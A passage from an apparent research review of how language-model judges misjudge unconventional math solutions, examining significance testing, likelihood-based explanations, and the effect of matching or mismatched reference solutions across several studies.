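This makes it possible to test the eight larger gaps without seeing the individual verdicts. The smallest of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash's gap of 69 items, is significant as long as the denominator is below about 1,240. Fully independent verdicts would give roughly 500, so grouping would have to more than double that figure to put the result in doubt. All eight gaps are therefore probably real. Claude 3.5 Haiku's smaller gap is significant only if the denominator is below 319, which would require strong pairing. Another solution is to resample whole problems at random and recalculate the gap each time, much as *A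 Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

The significance marks may be unreliable. In a related experiment, each detector also received a reference solution that matched the one under review, and Li and colleagues mark gaps as small as 1.5 points as significant. By McNemar's test, a gap of 15 items in 1,000 is significant only if the verdicts differ on fewer than 59 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B was wrong about 40% of the time on both sets, so it is hard to believe that its verdicts differed on so few. The experiments used three random seeds, so a more likely explanation is that the t-test compared the three runs. Variation between runs reflects only what Wang calls prediction noise, the randomness in a model's answers to fixed questions, and omits data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.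 In his example, one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and another always gets the same 52. Repeated runs would show the same lead of two every time, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Even a gap too large to be due to chance may not be caused by how unusual the methods are, because the alternatives differ from the conventional solutions in at least three other ways.

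The alternative solutions may contain harder arithmetic. In the election problem, the conventional solution adds 20 votes to 30, while the alternative multiplies 0.2 by 1.5. If models check decimals less reliably than whole numbers, they will misjudge the alternative more often, however common its method is. One control is to ask the models to check the calculations without the story. A stronger one uses problems where the supplied solution works in fractions and the alternative counts whole objects. On those problems, the models should do better on the alternatives than on the supplied solutions if fractions are the cause, but still do worse if the cause is the unusual method.

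The wording may be at fault instead, since people wrote the conventional solutions and GPT-4o wrote the alternatives. The control is a same-method rewrite by the same pipeline. GPT-4o would receive the original expression, without any rearrangement, and explain it under the same prompt. The reported gap then splits into two parts:

gap = (human text, usual method − GPT-4o text, usual method) + (GPT-4o text, usual method − GPT-4o text, other method).

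Only the second part could be conformity bias. A second rewrite of the same expression would be a null test, because any difference in accuracy between the two rewrites must come from chance or wording.

The part of the gap due to authorship could even be negative. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares language-model judges with a consequence-based scoring method on research-level mathematics. Compared with that method, the judges more often gave above-average scores to correct solutions by language models, and less often to correct solutions by people. If the same preference holds for school problems, GPT-4o's authorship made the alternatives more likely to be judged correct, and the effect of the solution method is larger than the reported gap. Li and colleagues used likelihood to examine a related question, whether the alternatives are unfamiliar to models as text.

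A third possibility, which applies only to the faulty solutions, is that the planted errors are harder to classify in the alternatives. A ratio such as 1.5 does not count anything in the word problem, so a model may struggle to decide whether a wrong ratio is a misquoted figure or an invented one. Researchers could test this by scoring separately whether the model noticed an error, found the faulty step, and named the error type. If the gap appears only in naming the type, the models have trouble with labels rather than with unusual methods. Human markers could also label the same errors, which would show whether those in the alternatives are harder for people too.

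Correct solutions contain no planted errors to name, so comparing false rejection rates rules out the third explanation. The other two remain possible, and the comparison would still need the controls for arithmetic and wording.

### A more direct measurement

A better experiment would report the false rejection rate separately for usual and unusual methods, along with accuracy on faulty solutions to reveal whether a judge simply accepts more solutions overall. Mazdarani and Toxtli reported false rejections separately, but they used a program to generate the detours. If each problem has one correct solution of each kind, every pair comes from a different problem and McNemar's test applies without adjustment, but the sample is smaller. With 200 problems, a five-point rise in the false rejection rate is ten more rejections, which is significant only if the two verdicts differ in 26 pairs or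 fewer.

Correct solutions also have more reliable labels. Zheng and colleagues had at least three experts mark each solution. On GSM8K, the first three agreed on 95.9% of the solutions that were finally labeled correct, but on only 66.7% of the faulty ones, where agreement meant identifying the same earliest wrong step.

The alternative solutions should come from people, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible source. It sorts solutions posted by the Art of Problem Solving community for 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions into 217 families of strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two pairs of coders sorted 30 of the problems independently and agreed on 93.3% of their decisions.

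In one problem, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, and the task is to find how many different towers of eight cubes the child can build. Two solutions rest on different ideas. The first is to count the towers separately for each color of leftover cube, which gives 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, or 1,260 in total. The second is to put the leftover cube on top, so that every tower of eight matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and the answer is 9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260.

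Yang and colleagues do not count a change in algebraic manipulation or order of calculation as a new strategy. Automatic Solution Permutation makes such changes, so by their standard many of its alternatives might use the same strategy as the original. The accuracy gap therefore does not necessarily predict how judges treat a solution based on a different idea.

The inventory can also be used to define which solutions are unusual for a model. Yang and colleagues asked four models from 2025 and 2026 to solve each problem in as many ways as they could. The models found between 100 and 150 of the 217 human strategies, and 42 strategies were not found by any model. Yet each model solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for a single solution, so the models could do most of the mathematics. An experimenter could ask the same models to judge human solutions from every family and test whether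 they reject the strategies they never produce more often than the ones they do.

Yang and colleagues tested how models solve problems, not how they judge solutions, so someone would still have to check and format the human solutions before using them to test judges. Some problems have only one recorded solution and can't supply a pair. The problems are all public, so a judge might accept an unusual solution because it was in the training data, which would hide some of the bias. With at most 80 pairs, the experiment could detect a large rise in false rejections but would probably miss a five-point rise.

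For problems closer to GSM8K, Park, Lim and Lim (2026) offer Bi-GSM8K, an English and Korean dataset with teacher solutions, student solutions and labels for the student's first error. They designed it partly to test how well models measure the similarity between student and teacher solutions. The correct student solutions that least resemble the teacher's could serve as alternatives if people wrote them and there are enough of them.

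## Whether unfamiliar text explains the gap

Li and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to unfamiliarity. In their view, a model that assigns a solution low probability understands it less well and so misjudges it more often. They tested this by comparing the probability that language models assigned to each solution with detection accuracy.

### The likelihood score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. For a question q and a solution with n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, the score is

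average log-likelihood = [log p(s₁ | q) + log p(s₂ | q, s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | q, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)] / n.

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so an average log-likelihood closer to zero means more predictable text. Perplexity is exp(−average log-likelihood) when the logarithms are natural, so it rises as the text becomes less predictable.

Without the division by n, a long solution would look improbable merely because it is long, since each extra token adds another negative number. The token probabilities in this example are invented:

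| Text | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | −1.38 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
| B | The same four, twice over | −2.76 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | −4.24 | −1.06 | 2.89 |

B's sum is twice as far from zero as A's, although its tokens are just as easy to predict. A and B have the same average, while C's average is further from zero because C contains two surprising tokens.

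Averaging over tokens can hide an unusual method, because a model may find the solution unlikely only where it changes direction. In the election problem, a model may give a low probability to starting with a ratio, but after "1 + 0.5 =" it will easily predict 1.5. Suppose that a 20-token solution has one token with a probability of 0.01 and 19 with a probability of 0.9. Its average log-probability is −0.33, slightly higher than A's, even though it contains a very unlikely token.

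Wording can also lower the likelihood score of a solution whose method is ordinary. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that likelihood varies with word order and sentence structure, even between sentences with the same meaning. A low score therefore means that the model gave the text a low probability, but it doesn't show that the model failed to understand the solution.

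### Accuracy in the four likelihood quarters

Li and colleagues sorted the conventional and alternative solutions into quarters by likelihood. Detection accuracy was higher in the more likely quarters, and the alternative solutions tended to be less likely than the conventional ones. They concluded that the models' weaker understanding of alternative solutions causes conformity bias.

The grouping could produce this pattern even if likelihood had no effect. Suppose a model judges 53% of conventional solutions and 43% of alternative solutions correctly, regardless of how likely the text is. If the quarters, from most to least likely, contain 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% conventional solutions, the model's accuracy in them is 51%, 49%, 47% and 45%. Accuracy rises with likelihood only because the likelier quarters contain more conventional solutions. Forming the quarters separately for conventional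 and alternative solutions would remove this effect. The effect cannot make the difference between quarters larger than the accuracy gap between the two kinds of solution, so a larger difference would need another explanation.

Problem difficulty could link likelihood to accuracy without either causing the other, because a hard problem may have a less predictable solution and also be harder to check. Each problem appears in both sets, so difficulty alone cannot explain why accuracy is lower on alternative solutions, but it can explain why accuracy differs between quarters.

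Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that a judge's difficulty with a question can be mistaken for a preference. They studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers when judging, in cases where the model's answer was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the model's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across their experiments, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on questions the judges had answered badly.

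Likelihoods were also unavailable for six of the ten general models, which are closed, so Li and colleagues used the average scores of the open models instead. Text with a low likelihood under Llama and Qwen models may not have one under Claude or Gemini. The substitution is most doubtful for GPT-4o, which wrote the alternative solutions and may assign them high likelihoods.

The models may have seen GSM8K's published solutions in training, and memorization may have raised the scores of the conventional solutions. In that case, the exact wording would be familiar as well as the method. Rewording these solutions without changing the method would show how much of their advantage in likelihood comes from the wording.

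### Better understanding or more favorable verdicts

Familiarity could help a judge understand a solution, so that the judge accepts more correct work and finds more errors. Or it could make the judge more favorable, so that the judge accepts more correct and incorrect work alike.

| Effect of familiar text | Accuracy on correct solutions | Accuracy on faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | Rises | Rises |
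| More favorable verdicts | Rises | Falls |

Four-fifths of the items in the paired experiment are faulty, so accepting more solutions would usually lower overall accuracy. If familiar text raised acceptance by ten points on correct and faulty solutions alike, overall accuracy could fall by as much as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Li and colleagues found higher accuracy on likelier text, so a tendency to accept familiar text is unlikely to explain their result by itself. Models could be more accurate on likelier text because they understand it better or because the problems are easier.

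There is some evidence that models favor familiar sources in mathematics too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested models as checkers of each other's solutions on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. However, a strong model's wrong solutions come mostly from hard problems, where any checker would struggle. Still, the result shows that a familiar source can go with more false acceptances, so familiarity does not always make a judge more accurate.

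### Perplexity and preference in other judging tasks

Most research on how likelihood affects model judges examines whether they favor likely text. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that models grading summaries preferred text with lower perplexity, which they called familiarity bias. Ohi and colleagues measured how much models overrated sentences relative to human raters, then correlated this with the sentences' log-likelihood. A correlation of zero means no likelihood bias. When the models rated whether sentences correctly expressed a set of data, the correlation was 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B.

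GPT-3.5's likelihoods were unavailable, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's for both judges. These likelihoods predicted overrating by GPT-3.5 better than overrating by Llama 2 itself. If the cause were each judge's familiarity with the text, one would expect the opposite. The likelihoods may instead reflect something about the sentences that affects many judges, such as clumsy wording or length. Length could matter because Ohi and colleagues did not divide by the number of tokens. Averaging likelihoods over several open models raises the same doubt, although dividing by length removes part of it.

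Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) asked in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* whether low perplexity explains self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they tested as judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's.

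They then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often models and people chose each answer. Four of the six open judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and later tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written one of the answers. This suggests that self-preference is partly a preference for predictable text.

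The link between perplexity and preference is only a correlation, and Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. Human preference is also a poor measure of correctness. In one of their examples, people and GPT-4 disagreed about which of two acceptable lists of blue items was better, which is a matter of taste, unlike whether a step of arithmetic is correct.

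Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the likelihood that each judge assigned to the answers it compared. The judges were models from four open families, the questions were open-ended, and no model judged its own answers. Models from all four families favored answers from their own family. Those answers had an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for answers from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable. When the researchers added likelihood to a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for same-family preference fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

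They warn against treating the 61% as the share caused by likelihood, because a third factor could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated by the judge. They also scored only the first 400 characters of each answer. They write that a direct test would change predictability while keeping quality fixed.

The most useful comparison for conformity bias is a study of languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges favor English answers merely because the text is more predictable to them. The judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, with the answers in English or one of 14 other languages. Zhou and colleagues calculated perplexity only over the words that gave the answer, so that stock phrases would not affect the score. The same approach would suit unusual solutions, where the change of method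 may appear in only a few tokens.

The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which means a linear relationship accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When Zhou and colleagues added the language of the answer to a regression that used perplexity alone, the prediction improved, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Perplexity therefore did not fully account for the preference for English.

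Part of the remaining language effect may come from imperfect measurement. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in each judge's usual style before scoring, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this rewriting could make perplexity look less important than it is. Their method would still improve on the quarter analysis. Applying it to the paired experiment would show whether judges still mark correct alternative solutions wrong more often than conventional ones of equal likelihood.

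### Judges and human-written code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that judges underrated code written by people. Eight models judged functions written by people and by the models themselves, with a description of the task but no reference solution. Software tests supplied the correct verdicts. For each judge and each author, Crupi and colleagues calculated

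bias coefficient = (functions accepted − functions that pass the tests) / functions judged.

For human-written Java functions, the coefficient averaged −0.37 across all eight judges and −0.45 across the five best. The paper appears to swap the labels of these two averages, so the labels here are based on the individual judges' coefficients. For code written by models, the averages were positive.

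The difference in sign could arise without any preference between human and machine code. Crupi and colleagues kept only tasks whose human-written function passed its tests, so the coefficient for human code is the false rejection rate with a minus sign and can never be positive. Much of the machine-written code was faulty, so a lenient judge can score above zero on it. For example, a judge that accepted 63% of functions at random would have a coefficient of −0.37 on the human code and, if 30% of the machine code passed the tests, +0.33 on the machine code.

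False rejection rates allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java functions but only 28% of all correct Java functions. Since the 28% includes the human-written functions, the model must have rejected correct machine-written ones less often.

Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may seem less natural to a language model, but they did not measure its likelihood. Task difficulty could again explain the gap, because the human functions cover every task, while correct machine code exists only for tasks that a model solved. Comparing correct human and machine functions for the same tasks would remove this difference.

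In a second experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had both accepted, and rewrote them without changing what they do, for instance by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. This is stronger evidence that the form of code affects verdicts, though not that its likelihood does. Some rewrites added a useless statement, which a reviewer might reasonably object to, and because the unchanged functions were not judged a second time, some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

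Other surface changes to code can make judges more lenient. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that longer variable names and comments vouching for the code tended to make verdicts more favorable, while misleading descriptions of the task tended to make them less favorable. The comments probably work through their meaning, so the text's likelihood probably doesn't explain all of these effects.

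### Changing the style of a correct answer

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the wording of answers while keeping their content fixed. They wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and rewrote every answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. An informal mathematics answer might begin "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style.

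For essays, both models took off points for every kind of rewriting:

| Rewriting of essays | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only one of the twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming was statistically significant. In that one, Qwen2.5-72B took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. If wording had no effect, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time.

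Slang and spelling mistakes almost certainly make a text less likely under a language model, so these results count against the idea that low likelihood alone makes models misjudge mathematics. But Qwen2.5-72B was clearly less accurate on the alternative solutions in the paired experiment, which suggests that a change of method lowers its accuracy more than a change of style does.

The evidence is limited, however. The models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, so differences are hard to see, and a single grade can hide a wrong verdict on one step. Jadhav and colleagues used answers that were meant to be correct, so they did not test whether odd wording makes an error harder to find. They also did not measure the likelihood of the text.

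### Separating likelihood from method

Establishing the cause would take one comparison that changes a solution's likelihood while keeping its method fixed, and another that does the reverse.

| Comparison | If likelihood is the cause | If the method is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, less likely wording | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Different method, equal likelihood | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

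If accuracy falls in both comparisons, both factors contribute. For the first comparison, an experimenter could write each conventional solution in several ways and measure the likelihood of each version with the model that will judge it. For the second, the experimenter could produce many versions of each alternative solution and keep those about as likely as the conventional one. Both comparisons require open models and separate results for correct and faulty solutions.

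Rewording a solution may change more than the probability a model assigns to it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced models' preference for their own text by replacing a few words with synonyms, but the preference returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Testing only one rewrite could therefore give a misleading result, and testing several degrees of rewording would be safer.

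Another approach is to make the solution more familiar without changing it. Before judging the election problem, for example, a model could read worked solutions to other problems that also calculate in shares. These should raise the probability the model assigns to the alternative solution's text without revealing anything about its answer. If they improved accuracy on alternative solutions more than examples that count votes or objects did, familiarity with the method would be a plausible cause. Showing the model a reference solution to the same problem is a less clean test, because it gives the model the answer as well as making the text more familiar.

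## How a reference solution changes the verdict

The effect of a reference solution depends on how closely it corresponds to the solution being judged. Li and colleagues tested their ten models with two kinds of reference. In the matching condition, each solution, whether conventional or alternative, came with a correct reference that used the same method. In the conventional condition, the models checked every solution against the worked solution from GSM8K. The conventional condition is closer to how teachers usually grade, because they have one worked solution for the whole class.

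### Results with the two kinds of reference

The table gives accuracy on the alternative solutions in percent and the accuracy gap in percentage points. A negative gap means the model did better on the alternatives.

| Model | Accuracy, no reference | Accuracy, conventional reference | Accuracy, matching reference | Gap, no reference | Gap, conventional reference | Gap, matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
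| **Small models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 8.8 | 28.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34.7 | 38.9 | 57.9 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.5 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 20.5 | 33.7 | −0.7 | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.3 | 22.2 | 51.2 | 8.4 | 32.2 | 3.2 |
| **Large models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 53.3 | 73.8 | 9.5 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
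| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7 | 59.4 | 81.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 48.8 | 79.4 | 7.2 | 28.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.8 | 43.5 | 60.8 | 7.5 | 15.8 | −1.5 |

With matching references, the gap for the large models shrank from about 8 points to about 2, and two of those models did slightly better on the alternatives. With the conventional reference, the gap widened to between 16 and 29 points for the large models and reached 32 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

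The gap widened even though average accuracy improved on both kinds of solution. When the models received the conventional reference, accuracy on the alternatives rose in nine of the ten, and by an average of 8 points across all ten. Accuracy on the conventional solutions rose by an average of about 24 points, roughly three times as much. GPT-4o, for example, went from 43.4% to 53.3% on the alternatives and from 52.9% to 75.5% on the conventional solutions.

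Li and colleagues say this amplifies the bias, which is true of the gap. They also warn that a mismatched reference can sometimes make detection worse. In these results, only Llama-3.1-8B did worse than with no reference, by 0.4 points, or 4 items in 1,000.

A reference that uses another method still helps, possibly because it gives the final answer. In the leaf problem, only the hallucination changed that answer. If the same is true of the other problems, comparing final answers exposes a quarter of the faulty solutions, or 200 in each set. Catching 80 more of these would be enough for an 8-point rise. A breakdown by type of error would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues do not give one.

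Because the score pools correct and faulty solutions, these gains do not show that the models rejected fewer correct alternatives.

### Why the matching reference is generous

The matching reference is the solution before Li and colleagues inserted the error. A correct solution is therefore identical to its reference, and a faulty one differs from it only at the error, because the later steps do not carry the error forward.

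Suppose the third step of the alternative election solution reads 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The matching reference has 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the same place, so a program that knew no arithmetic could find the faulty step by comparing the two texts. The conventional reference, however, has 20 + 10 = 30 votes in its third step. To use it, the judge has to read further, find that A and B together have 50 of the 100 votes, and work out that their combined share is 0.5.

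A judge that only compared texts would accept all 200 correct solutions. If GPT-4o accepted all 200 in the alternative set, then its other 538 correct verdicts were on faulty solutions, and it diagnosed the error in 67% of those. Comparing texts does not name the error, which may explain many of the failed diagnoses. Under the same assumption, Qwen2.5-72B diagnosed only 51%, a poor result for a model that was given the original solution.

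The small gaps in the matching condition are weak evidence that the models had learned to accept unusual methods, because the models may have had less need to follow the method of either solution. A real marker also has no corrected version of a pupil's faulty work. Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Ask-Before-Detection, in which a model writes a reference to fit each solution. The matching condition shows roughly how much such a reference could help if it were perfect.

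### How much a mismatch matters

The accuracy gap is between two sets of solutions that differ in wording and arithmetic as well as method. A cleaner comparison uses the same alternative solutions and changes only the reference. On average, the models scored 21 points lower with the conventional reference than with the matching one. The solutions' wording and arithmetic can't explain that difference, but part of it arises because the matching reference makes the task easy.

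False rejections of correct solutions cannot explain the whole difference. Llama-3.1-70B gave 306 fewer right verdicts with the conventional reference. The set contains only 200 correct solutions, so at least 106 of the lost verdicts were on faulty ones. The same calculation gives at least 90 for Qwen2.5-7B. On those faulty solutions, the models may have flagged a valid step that departed from the reference, missed the planted error, or misnamed it.

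The wording of the prompt could also matter. The prompt without a reference included a reminder that a question may have several acceptable solutions. Li and colleagues do not print the prompt they used with a reference, so it is unclear whether it kept the reminder or how it described the reference's purpose. An instruction to mark against the reference would itself encourage a model to object to a different method. Comparing how often models reject the 200 correct alternatives with and without the conventional reference would show directly whether a mismatched reference causes false rejections.

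### Correcting the student's own solution

Srivatsa and colleagues tried a more realistic way to match the reference to the solution. They asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 student attempts at GSM8K problems (VtG) and in 2,077 solutions to harder problems from the PRM800K dataset. Each model did this with no reference, with the dataset's own "gold" solution, and with a corrected version of the student's solution. The model wrote the corrected version itself after reading the problem, the gold solution and the student's attempt, with instructions to change only the parts that were wrong.

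The table shows how often each model found the right step, in percent. Choosing a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K, where solutions are more than twice as long.

| Model | VtG, no reference | VtG, gold | VtG, corrected | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, gold | PRM800K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
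| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The gold solution helped every model except Qwen2.5-72B-Math on VtG. The corrected solution usually helped more than the gold solution, especially for Llama3-70B, which gained almost 12 more points on VtG. GPT-4o gained only one more point on VtG, which may be chance, but nearly six more on the harder problems. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google built for teaching, gained little from the corrections. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that its training had already taught it to use the gold solution well.

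Even with a corrected solution, no model found the first error in more than 65% of the VtG attempts. The corrected solution resembles the matching reference of Li and colleagues, except that the model had to write it. If the model overlooks an error while correcting, the error stays in the reference, so comparing the two texts will not reveal it.

#### The failure of Qwen2.5-72B-Math

This seems to have happened to Qwen2.5-72B-Math. Its accuracy on VtG fell from 45.0% without a reference to 19.1%, about the level of random guessing, with its own corrections. It often left the student's first wrong step unchanged and added errors in later steps to make the final answer match the gold solution. In one example it gave several contradictory values for the same unknown. In the hand check, only 69.6% of its corrections were correct, a far lower share than for any other model.

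The model could do the mathematics. It solved 83% of the VtG problems by itself, and in the example it could solve the step it had failed to correct. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that its developers tuned it for solving problems, not for criticizing solutions.

The gold solution also lowered the model's accuracy on VtG, from 45.0% to 30.4%, which bad corrections cannot explain. But on PRM800K the gold solution raised accuracy from 21.9% to 28.5%. Srivatsa and colleagues nevertheless write as if any reference made the model worse.

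#### Similarity between the reference and the attempt

Srivatsa and colleagues also used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, to measure how closely each reference followed the student's attempt up to the first error. On VtG, the gold solutions scored 89.5 and the corrected ones scored between 94.8 and 96.2.

A classifier was then trained to predict whether a model would find the error, using features of the problem, the reference solution and the attempt. The attempt's similarity to the reference solution was the most important feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, compared with 13.1% for the position of the error and only 1.1% for whether the model could solve the problem.

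This supports the idea that a well-matched reference makes errors easier to find, but a feature's importance in a classifier does not prove that it causes the result. The classifier also fitted the data almost perfectly (F1 score of 0.996), so it may have partly memorized its training examples.

Similarity alone does not make a correction useful for finding errors. On VtG, Qwen2.5-72B-Math's corrections scored 95.0 for similarity and Llama3-70B's scored 94.8, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math found 19% of the errors with its corrections, while Llama3-70B found 61%. The score covers only the text before the first error, so a correction can score high and still leave the error in place.

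All the attempts were faulty, so these results do not directly measure false rejection. They do show that a reference's usefulness depends on how well it fits the student's work and whether the judge can use it.

### False solutions in physics marking

A reference can also be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave five models deliberately false reference solutions to test whether the models would check the physics themselves. The researchers created each false solution with a small mechanical change to the correct answer. The 1,151 questions came from English school examinations and university textbooks, and most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers to be graded, and three people had marked them.

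The table shows the average difference between a model's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available. The human markers differed from their majority verdict by about 5%.

| Model | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
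| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

Every model graded more accurately with a correct reference solution than with none, and much less accurately with an incorrect one. Many of the new errors were nearly as large as possible, because the models gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the incorrect solution.

The clearest evidence of false rejection comes from the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, since any error on these is a mark wrongly withheld. On average, the five models Yeadon and colleagues tested withheld about 8% of the marks without a solution, about 8% with the true solution and about 47% with the false one. With the false solution, individual models withheld between roughly 29% and 60%. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

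The models marked this way partly because the prompt instructed them to be strict and to compare the answer with the solution provided. The prompt also instructed them to give credit for a different method if it was clearly correct, but this did not help much when the final answers disagreed. A human examiner with the same instructions and a misprinted answer key might also take off marks. Yeadon and colleagues did not give false solutions to human markers, so it is unknown how much worse the models are than humans.

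The models still tended to rank better answers above worse ones when given the false solution. The rank correlation between model and human marks fell from 0.72–0.85 without a solution to 0.59–0.74 with the false one. This suggests that the models did not defer to it completely. If they had only checked for agreement with it, they would have given almost no marks to right and wrong answers alike, and their marks would have had little relation to the human ones.

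More reasoning did not reliably reduce the error. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step cut its error with false solutions from 36.9% to 25.3%, but DeepSeek-Reasoner, a related model that reasons before it answers by default, had an error of 39.1%. DeepSeek-Reasoner was also less accurate with a true solution than without one. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that its longer reasoning may focus on the comparison with the solution and so make the model defer to it more.

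#### Correct answers in an unexpected form

When the models had the true solution, the number of questions on which all five gave full marks to an answer that the human markers had given zero fell from 13 to 2. But the number on which all five gave zero to a fully correct answer rose from 9 to 12.

According to Yeadon and colleagues, the difference arises because seeing the right number can reveal that a plausible answer is wrong, but does not remove a judge's objection to the form of a correct answer. The official solution may also give the judge a narrower template to hold that answer to. One textbook question asked how much longer a 100-meter soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and all five models gave the more exact 9.361 a score of zero when they had not seen the official answer. Other rejected answers were rough estimates, such as the number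 of books a library could hold, or sound explanations in unexpected words.

The rise from 9 to 12 is too small to show that true solutions cause false rejections, and the average loss on fully correct answers hardly changed. The results do suggest that a reference helps models catch wrong answers more than it helps them recognize right ones. The same could be true in Li and colleagues' experiment, since most of its items were faulty.

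### Wrong references in competition mathematics

Longer mathematical solutions give a similar result. In *CLIFF*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a training method in which a judge finds the first mistake in a model's solution, so that training can treat the steps before and after it differently. To test the judges, they selected 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to competition-style problems. Alongside each of these, the judge saw either its own solution to the problem, a correct reference or a deliberately incorrect one.

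Han and colleagues label the two kinds of mistake inconsistently. They describe rejecting a correct solution as a false positive, but their explanation of the "false negatives" only makes sense if those are the rejections. They suggest that some of these false negatives may be justified, because the automatic checker that labeled the solutions could have accepted a right answer reached by guesswork or flawed reasoning. The table therefore counts the reported false negatives as false rejections. "Frontier model" is a leading model that they do not name.

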